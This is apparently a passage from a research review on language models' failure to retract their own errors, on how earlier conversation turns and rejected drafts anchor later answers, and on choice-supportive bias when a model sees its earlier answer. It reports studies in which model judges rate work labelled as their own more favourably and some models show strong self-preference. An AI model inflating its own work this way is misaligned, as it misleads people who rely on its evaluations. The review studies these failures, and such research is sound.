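"Belief" here means a classifier's output. GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong trivia answers used to train the classifiers, so their scores may partly reflect how plausible an answer is to the model. The classifiers also predicted retraction less well in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Yang and Jia next tested for a causal effect with a method called steering. They took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong trivia answers, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations at the last token of the model's answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions. The last column is calculated from the paper's precision figures.

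| Steering | Stopped right after the answer | Retracted wrong answers | Retracted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 25.8% | 3% |
| Towards "this is wrong" | 0.2% | 92.7% | 87% |
| Towards "this is right" | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0% |

Steering controls whether the model retracts an answer, but it doesn't make the model better at choosing which answers to retract. The steered model retracted right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

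Models fail to retract some errors because they stop right after giving the answer. A model that ends its reply after "Hillary Clinton" never writes the birthplace that would expose the error. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the name to keep the reply going, Llama retracted 57.4% of its wrong birthplace answers without any steering. Steering still raised that rate to 97.2% or lowered it to 32.1%. Adding "is" made no real difference on the celebrity questions, perhaps because a sentence about a famous person seldom goes on to mention the parents. Stopping early is also not the only cause, since Qwen2.5 almost never stopped right after a birthplace answer and still retracted few of its wrong ones.

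### Review in a fresh session

If a model's own earlier text keeps it from retracting errors, a simple remedy is to remove that text. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions: a fresh session with only the finished work, a fresh session with the work and the original request, the original session with the whole conversation, and the whole conversation plus the model's own first review.

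Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. The fresh session given only the work scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, the fresh session given the request 23.8%, and the second review in the original session 21.7%.

In the first of three runs, the fresh session that saw only the work did better than the other three conditions, with medium to large effect sizes. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the differences, was 0.72 against the second review in the original session, 0.57 against the fresh session with the request, and 0.52 against the single review. Over all the usable runs, only the advantage over the second review remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). Song had to exclude one run of the single review because its records could not be verified, and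 including it would have made all three differences significant. A fresh session therefore seems better for a second review, but the experiment doesn't establish that it beats a single review in the original session.

Even the finding about second reviews is uncertain, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions in Korean.

Song did not measure the blind spot directly, because a fresh session removes the conversation history and shortens the text as well as changing whose work it appears to be. The single review in the original session found 28.3% of the planted errors, slightly more than the 27.1% found in the fresh session. Song therefore found no gap like Tsui's, possibly because all of Song's reviewers were told to look for errors, while Tsui's models had to start checking on their own.

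### Habit or belief

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the scarcity of self-correction in training text, as Zhang and colleagues also suspected. Tsui adds that human raters prefer clean answers. In five ordinary datasets used to train chat models, the median example contained no correction markers. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170, partly because reasoning traces are much longer.

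Fine-tuning gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them not about mathematics, and its blind spot on the benchmark fell by 76.0%. On the school problems, the model went from correcting 1.9% of its own errors to correcting 36.3%. It also went from correcting 65.2% of the user's errors to 55.6%, which shrinks the measured blind spot too, but most of the improvement came from the model correcting more of its own errors.

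Whether a model learns to retract its errors probably depends on the kind of rechecking in its training text. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces with more rechecks, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 3.75 percentage points, while the gain from later rechecks grew by only 0.3 points. They had selected traces that repeated the right answer more than six times, so these examples mostly taught the models to confirm answers.

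The rival explanation is that the model's internal state still represents the answer as true. The main evidence for this is Yang and Jia's steering results. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) add support using a different method in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request to verify it, predicted very well which errors the model would later flag. When the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored the original activations at that position alone, the model regained about 74% of its lost ability to detect errors.

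A recheck that relies on a mistaken internal state may repeat the mistake. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a small reasoning model's activations so that a request for a haiku about a cellphone registered as one about a quark. When asked to quote the request, the model wrote "Write a haiku about a quark", even though its context included a plain reminder of the true topic. This artificial edit is far from an ordinary error, but the result shows that a model can fail a check even when the correct text is in its context.

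Habit and the model's internal state seem to explain different steps in retraction. The results with "Wait" and with Qwen3's reasoning mode support habit, because the model already had the knowledge and needed only a prompt to use it. The belief score and the steering results support the internal state, which affects both whether the model keeps writing and what it concludes. Training can change that state. After Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 8B to say whether each answer was correct, it retracted 84.5% of its wrong birthplace answers, and its belief score tracked the truth more closely. Measuring that score before and after "Wait" would show whether the word changes what the model treats as true or only gives it a chance to check.

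## How earlier turns anchor later ones

A mistake that a model doesn't retract stays in the context as input to every later reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which users explain what they want a little at a time, and measured how much performance models lose when they answer too early and have to revise.

### Questions that arrive in pieces

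Laban and colleagues split each of 600 benchmark instructions into pieces. The instructions covered tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later turns. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

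Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower when a model received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when it received the whole instruction at once. This is a relative figure; the paper also describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%. When the models received all the pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Two models tested separately on translation showed no clear loss. A model can translate each new pair of sentences without changing its earlier translations, whereas in the snowball problem, the detail about melting changes the whole answer.

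The models mostly kept the ability to solve the problems when the instruction was split across turns. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The 90th percentile score in each set of ten fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Making GPT-4o's token choices as predictable as possible cut this gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction, but left it at about 30 points in the split conversations. A small difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

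Models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. The earlier the first attempt came, the worse the final answer tended to be. This correlation doesn't prove that early attempts caused the worse answers, and Laban and colleagues also found that models neglected the middle turns and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models.

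Another of their tests better isolates the effect of the history. At the end of a split conversation, the user repeated every piece in a single message. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when the bulleted list, which held the same information, was the first message of a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% and 84.4%, respectively. The models had all the information in both cases, so the earlier turns probably account for most of the difference.

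### A history of mistakes

Old errors can also cause new ones on questions the model has not yet answered. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + D(k)

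Here S(t) is the total after turn t, and D(k) is the dictionary's number for the new word k. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total. A turn could therefore count as correct even if the previous total was wrong.

Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Length alone could have caused this drop, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past replies with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

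Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors. This may be because models learn how to do a task from examples in their context. Larger models are better at this, so when the examples are full of mistakes, they may learn to make mistakes too.

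Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers, so thinking seems to have helped because the models ignored their old answers rather than because they found the mistakes in them. Asking other models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and asking models to recheck their total at every turn gave mixed results.

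The sums are artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read published descriptions of failed runs by AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step of a real task was wrong.

### Drafts the model has already rejected

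Thinking protects models less when the earlier attempt is at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions in the prompt. They instructed the models to check each draft before writing a new solution. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so a model was usually given another model's work.

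The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

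Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics sets, and the strongest commercial models lost little or nothing. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the three reference models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the losses on easier problems would probably be smaller.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong and warning them not to copy it still left large accuracy losses on most tasks. The researchers then looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly labeled the draft incorrect. In those attempts, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered most of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, still reached only 33.9% on the competition problems in the table, even though selecting these attempts should have helped it, since it had already identified the draft as wrong.

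Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, to measure how much models took from earlier drafts. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count how many edits turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. This held even when the prompt had labelled the draft as wrong, so a model can reject a draft's answer and still follow its approach.

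This matters for systems that repeatedly prompt a model to improve its own work. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell as it kept revising its previous answer. Sampling separate answers and taking the most common one raised its accuracy.

### The same answer, several times over

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put the same answer into the conversation history up to ten times. In their main set-up, the user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user asks the question again without commenting on the answer. The researchers picked the wrong answer at random from the available options, so the model might not have made that mistake itself.

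One paper tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions with four options. After ten repetitions, the planted wrong answer accounted for 75% to 99% of errors, depending on the model. After two repetitions, the range was 45% to 87%. The paper's summary that "a large fraction" of errors (above 75%) repeat the planted mistake therefore holds for all seven models only after ten repetitions. Random choice among the three wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time, so 45% is only a modest effect.

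Nam and colleagues also report that the models became more confident. They measured this by asking each question 50 times and calculating the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks all four equally often. Gemma 2 9B's entropy fell from 0.86 with no history to 0 after ten repetitions, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 1.16 to 0.48. This shows that the answers became more consistent, but the models might not have reported more confidence if asked.

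Earlier turns also affected larger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% of their accuracy on geometry problems when earlier turns contained wrong answers. On controversial claims, they abandoned their usual position in 28% of answers when an earlier reply had taken the opposite position, compared with under 5% when there was no such reply.

The effect also occurred when the earlier reply wasn't wrong and nobody had objected to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts at an open-ended question from a public dataset. After Nam and colleagues put one of those replies into the conversation history five times, the average fell to 8.

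### Tracing failures to earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, tried to measure what share of failures in long conversations come from earlier replies. They split problems into pieces, as Laban and colleagues had done, and kept only failures on problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received the whole problem at once. GPT-4o then assigned each failure one of three causes: an earlier reply that contained an error, an earlier reply that looked right but misled the model, or a new mistake in the final turn. It attributed 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies.

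GPT-4o also rated how closely the final reply followed the reasoning of the previous one. The similarity was mostly strong, and about equally strong whether the final answer was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that models reuse earlier reasoning whatever its quality, which they call contextual inertia. But reuse is often sensible. If the last message changes one number in a calculation, a good reply will look much like the previous one. The 70 to 90% figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgement of what caused a failure, which is weaker evidence than removing the earlier replies and rerunning the test.

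Their second set-up is closer to a dispute over an answer. The user first states the whole problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. Chen and colleagues describe models as ignoring such corrections, but the four small models they tested were more accurate with corrections than when the user gave the facts in pieces. Before any extra training, the models scored between 58.5% and 81.4% on mathematics with corrections, and between 47.0% and 77.2% with the facts in pieces. Perhaps the first message helped by showing the structure of the problem.

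### Imitation, false premises and defence

All these experiments show that earlier text affects later answers, but it can do so through different processes.

A model may imitate a pattern, and the running totals are the clearest example. Each turn asks for a new sum, so the model has no old answer to keep, and the scoring does not penalize a wrong starting total. Gemini's repeated replies to open-ended questions also look like imitation. Contextual drag does too when the model has rejected the draft, because a model can hardly be defending a solution it has just called incorrect.

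A model may also rely on a false premise. Suppose it assumes that no snowballs melt, works out an answer, and treats that answer as settled when the next piece of information arrives. Even if all its later steps are sound, the result will still be wrong. Building on earlier conclusions is normally reasonable, though, because a model that reworked everything at every turn would be slow and inconsistent.

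Defending a position is different because the model is given evidence against its answer and argues for the answer anyway or explains the evidence away, as Bing's chatbot did when it changed the date. This is the process that deserves to be called stubbornness when the evidence warrants a change.

Imitation isn't over-stubbornness, because the model isn't holding on to an answer. Relying on a false premise isn't either, as long as nothing in the context contradicts the premise. If the user has corrected the premise and the model still uses it, that is also over-stubbornness, though the model may simply have failed to carry one new number through its calculation.

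A follow-up question could help tell these processes apart. If the model is imitating its earlier answers, its answers to new questions of the same kind should also get worse. If it relied on a false premise, it should recover once it replaces that premise. If it is defending its position, it should argue against the correction. Most of the studies so far could not have shown any defence, because their simulated users never objected. Their results show that early answers strongly influence later ones, but they are weak evidence that models resist correction.

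### Deleting the model's replies

If a model's earlier replies anchor its later ones, a system could leave them out of the conversation history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations from two public collections. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered with the full history and with a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

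Removing all the model's past replies and keeping only the user's messages made the answers slightly worse. Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping the full history. Deleting the user's earlier messages as well made the answers much worse. One reason models could do without their past replies is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

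On arithmetic problems split into pieces, deleting the model's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is evidence that the replies cause some of the failures, and it is more direct than GPT-4o's reading of transcripts. But accuracy did not fully recover, so something else about these conversations also makes them hard.

Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for cases in which an earlier reply had contaminated a later one. It flagged 104 of 729 turns by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). In one example from another model, a user who had received code for one data analysis method asked for a different one, and the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first. The most common type, with 39 cases, was a reply that followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction. These cases come closest to over-stubbornness, since many of the users were correcting the model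 or adding details.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the contamination disappeared in every case they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies matters, not just the length of the context. The test partly guarantees this result, because a model can't carry over a false fact or a faulty line of code that is no longer in the context.

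### Training towards the one-message answer

Training can also weaken the pull of old replies. Chen and colleagues started from the fact that a model usually does better when it gets all the information in one message. They used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = V + A / G

V is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A measures how likely the original model is to write the same reply when given all the facts in one message, calculated as the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. G is the number of replies the model generates for each conversation during training, and dividing A by G keeps A from outweighing correctness. A reply therefore gets a higher reward if it resembles what the original model would have written without the misleading history.

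Before training, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 63.8% of the mathematics problems that arrived in pieces. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 80.3%, and adding the extra term A raised it to 85.7%. Most of the gain came from practising on long conversations. A did not help when the user corrected wrong values. Accuracy there was 66.9% before training, 83.6% after training without A, and 82.2% with it. Chen and colleagues found that, after training with A, the model's final replies still followed its good earlier replies closely but followed bad ones less.

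Other training methods show that this balance is hard to get right. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. With one wrong draft in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, but by only 2 to 7 points on three other sets. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts. Nam and colleagues trained small models on histories with planted mistakes. This made the models much more accurate after such histories but did not reliably help them correct their own successive attempts.

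### Finding the faulty turn

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to collect everything they have said into one message and send it in a new chat. This keeps the user's information and drops the model's replies. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to be more selective with Loci, a method that estimates which earlier exchange the model misunderstood.

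They tested it on a version of Twenty Questions. The assistant asks yes/no questions, and each exchange rules out some of the possible targets. If the assistant guesses wrong, it may have misread an earlier reply and ruled out the true target. For each exchange i, Loci calculates

c(i) = Σ b(x) × [1 − k(i, x)]

The sum runs over all possible targets x. The term b(x) is the probability that x is the true target, given all the exchanges and the failed guess. The term k(i, x) is 1 if the assistant's reading of exchange i leaves x possible, and 0 otherwise. So c(i) is the total probability of the targets that this reading excludes. If a reading excludes targets that the other evidence makes likely, it is probably wrong. Loci removes a reading if c(i) is high, asks the user to confirm it if c(i) is moderate, and otherwise keeps it.

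In free conversations between language models, Loci took an average of 8.1 further interactions to find the target after a wrong guess. Starting over took 41.8, because this kind of restart threw away nearly everything the assistant had learned. The best of the other methods, which checked the latest exchange first, took 20.2. Morosini and colleagues also prompted the assistant's own model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify the exchanges it had misread. With the same repair method, recovery took 41% fewer interactions when Loci chose the exchanges than when the model did. Loci needs a complete list of possible targets and assumes that the user doesn't change their mind, and few ordinary conversations meet both conditions.

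### When the error is outside the conversation

Deleting a wrong reply from a chat can remove the error completely. But if an agent's mistake also changed a file or a database, the history may be the only sign that something needs fixing. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when someone cleans the history without fixing the mistake.

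Pakhomov and colleagues had agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They stopped the agents at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, either edited the history or left it unchanged, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the history unchanged, 50% of the next few open or wrong entries were right at the end. When they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, the share fell to 44%, even though the right value was now in the context. When they left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

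A model that reads that an entry is finished has little reason to look at it again. Here that premise was false, and the person who cleaned the history had supplied it. Reliance on the false premise can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the loss fell on other entries. Besides being true, unlike the rewritten history, the note came from the user and made clear that work remained. Writing such a note also requires knowing the right value, and software that manages an agent's history often won't know it.

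A second experiment varied the actual outcome of a database change as well as the reported one. Just after an agent made the change, the researchers set the database to its state before or after it. Separately, they showed the next model a message saying that the change had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
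|---|---|---|
| "Succeeded" | 28% | 49% |
| "Failed" | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true, whichever message it was. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. In six of the eight models, the benefit of a success message clearly depended on whether the change had happened. The researchers created the mismatches between message and outcome themselves, so the figures don't show how often software that shortens or repairs histories causes them.

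## What changes when a model sees its own earlier answer

Deleting a model's old replies removes its answers, the reasoning behind them and any mistakes in that reasoning. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) changed much less. They asked a model to choose between two options, then asked again, either showing or hiding the single letter that gave its first choice. A model has a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology, if merely seeing that it chose an answer earlier makes it more confident in that answer.

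### The same question, asked twice

Each question gave two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, which made the task hard enough that Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, got only about three quarters of the answers right.

The second prompt repeated the exchange, either with the model's reply ("My answer is b") or with "xx" in place of the letter. It then described another language model, trained on the same dataset, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

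The researchers also needed to know how confident the model was in its first answer. They didn't ask it. Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate, and they converted the scores for "a" and "b" into a confidence:

confidence(i) = exp(x(i) / τ) / Σ exp(x(j) / τ)

Here x(i) is the score for option i, the sum runs over all the options, and τ is a constant that makes the result less extreme. The researchers set τ to 3.3 because this value best matched Gemma's confidence to its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. With this setting, a confidence that would otherwise be 99% becomes about 80%.

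The researchers could record the model's first answer and its confidence in that answer, then run the model again on a text that contained neither. This leaves the model with no memory of its choice, which would be impossible with a person.

### What the visible answer did

Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

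When its first answer is hidden, the model "changes its mind" only in a loose sense, because it can't withdraw an answer it can't see. It answers again, and the second answer may differ by chance. Judging from the averages, the two answers differed in about 12% of cases when there was no advice. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it.

Gemma still responded to the advice when its earlier answer was visible. It followed an opposing adviser more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, and this effect was about as strong with the answer visible as with it hidden.

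Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When there was no advice, Gemma kept every visible answer, so its accuracy could not have improved, but its confidence still rose. Some increase might seem reasonable, since a model's answers vary between runs and an earlier one is a little extra evidence about what it knows, but Gemma's confidence ended up well above its accuracy.

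### How far the advice should have moved it

Whether 39.2% is too stubborn or 85.0% too yielding depends on how much the advice was worth. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian observer, an imaginary reasoner that starts from the model's own confidence and updates it exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If p is the initial confidence and a is the adviser's accuracy, the observer's confidence after opposing advice is

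p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator is the probability that the model was right and the adviser wrong. The denominator adds the probability that the model was wrong and the adviser right. With two options, these are the only ways they can disagree.

The result falls below one half exactly when p is smaller than a, so an ideal observer should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in its first answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched much too easily. When the stated accuracy was 50%, it switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was at least about 0.77. At 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96, compared with the ideal 0.60 and 0.70.

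Opposing advice also moved Gemma's confidence too far. With the answer hidden, confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. With the answer visible, the factor was about 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it. Advice that agreed with Gemma had a factor of 1.095 with the answer hidden. Gemma therefore overweighted disagreement much more than agreement, which is the reverse of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential, but they did not test this.

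One weakness of the comparison is that the formula assumes the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although the prompt said that both had learned from the same dataset. If they tend to miss the same cities, the formula gives disagreements the wrong weight. This might explain some of the gap, but it can't justify changing an answer because an adviser that is right half the time disagrees.

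### Two biases that partly cancel

An illustrative case shows how the two biases combine. Suppose the model's initial confidence is 0.80 and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees.

- **Ideal observer.** The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. The probability of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The new confidence is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, a drop of 0.17.
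- **Answer hidden.** A drop 2.58 times as large is about 0.43, which leaves 0.37.
- **Answer visible.** A drop 2.0 times as large is about 0.34, which leaves 0.46. The boost of 0.21 from seeing the answer brings this up to about 0.67.

The ideal observer keeps its answer but becomes less confident in it. The model that can't see its earlier answer is expected to switch, while the model that can see it is expected to keep it. The second model's confidence should be only slightly too high, because its two errors nearly cancel.

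The averages don't apply to every case, because with a 90% accurate adviser the same arithmetic would put the hidden-answer confidence below zero, which is impossible. But the arithmetic does suggest when the biases should cancel. The boost from seeing the earlier answer is roughly fixed, while the overreaction grows with the strength of the advice. A model that sees its answer should therefore be overconfident after weak objections and underconfident after strong ones.

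The next table shows the average difference between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.001 | 0.210 | −0.300 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | 0.144 | −0.338 | 0.007 |
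| GPT-4o | −0.154 | 0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

Both Gemma models came closer to the ideal under opposing advice when they could see their earlier answer. The bias that makes them stubborn also kept them from giving in to that advice. However, these are signed averages, so an average of 0.007 could result from many cases of too much confidence cancelling out many cases of too little.

GPT-4o behaved differently. Without advice, it changed its answer in 35.2% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible, so it had a choice-supportive bias. But when the adviser disagreed, it switched in 87.9% of cases with the answer hidden and 83.8% with it visible. The bias therefore doesn't guarantee stubbornness, because a strong enough tendency to defer can outweigh it.

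OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, behaved more like Gemma. When the advice opposed its earlier answer, it switched in 36.2% of cases if it could see that answer and 81.8% if it could not, though the researchers tested only 150 questions per condition and could not measure its confidence. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so its results provide little information about either bias.

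All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the task differs greatly from an ordinary dispute because the model answered with one letter and the adviser offered only a letter and a percentage, without reasons. A user who explains why an answer is wrong gives the model an argument to check, and the experiment didn't test whether seeing its earlier answer makes a model worse at checking one. The pattern extends beyond questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its earlier answer was visible. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on mathematics problems, although these too were multiple-choice.

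### Copying, context or authorship

A visible answer could influence a model for more ordinary reasons than commitment to its own choice. Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations on Gemma 3 12B.

Gemma might simply copy the letter of its earlier answer without rereading the question. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed this answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its real answer. If it were only copying, the two rates would have been equal. Gemma still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on this easy task, although some of these cases may reflect the advice, which varied as before.

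Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the parameters. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the facts needed to check it were both in the context. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with about 19 for real cities. The paper's main text reports no significant difference between the two experiments, but a figure caption says the effect was significantly smaller with invented cities. If the caption is right, the greater weight of context may explain a little of the bias, but most of it remains.

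Finally, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and not from anchoring on any visible answer.

This last control is the main evidence that authorship matters, but besides changing the author, the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. If a model can answer a question fairly well, there is some reason to rely on its own answer and less reason to rely on one from a model of unknown accuracy. To separate ownership from reliability, the prompt would have to state the same accuracy for both models.

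### Does a label of ownership matter?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, isolated the effect of the label better and tested newer models. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each pick 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no new text, a judge could not favour its own style.

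The researchers paired a judge model's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had rated about equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The judge scored selections 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were labeled as its own. Which model had actually made the selection made no measurable difference.

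Both labels contributed to this gap in six of the ten models. Compared with their unlabelled scores, these models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less when the work was labelled as its own.

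The lowered scores suggest another explanation for the result of Kumaran and colleagues' control. Perhaps any visible answer sways the model somewhat, and the words "another LLM" cancelled that effect by making the model discount the answer. Showing an answer without naming its source would help decide between the two explanations.

The self-label doesn't raise every score either. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Rating a selection of story ingredients, which has no right answer, also differs from deciding whether to correct a fact.

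In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that stating who had produced an item changed models' ratings of it only slightly. Placing the item in the model's own earlier turn often made the ratings much more favourable, especially when the model really had produced it. Chae and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this, because 0.43 points is only about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale. Labels appear to have a real but modest effect on ratings, so it is surprising that a change of wording removed Gemma's bias completely. The remark about unknown accuracy may be part of the reason.

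Labels can have much larger effects when the subject is the model itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), giving GPT and Gemini models a true or false identity greatly changed how much they favoured themselves, and telling them to be neutral reduced the favouritism only modestly.

Earlier work on choice-supportive bias in models used the term in its older sense, in which a person who has chosen between two options later credits the chosen one with good features and the rejected one with bad ones. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found this pattern in language models. The bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and grew when the model perceived itself to be in control.

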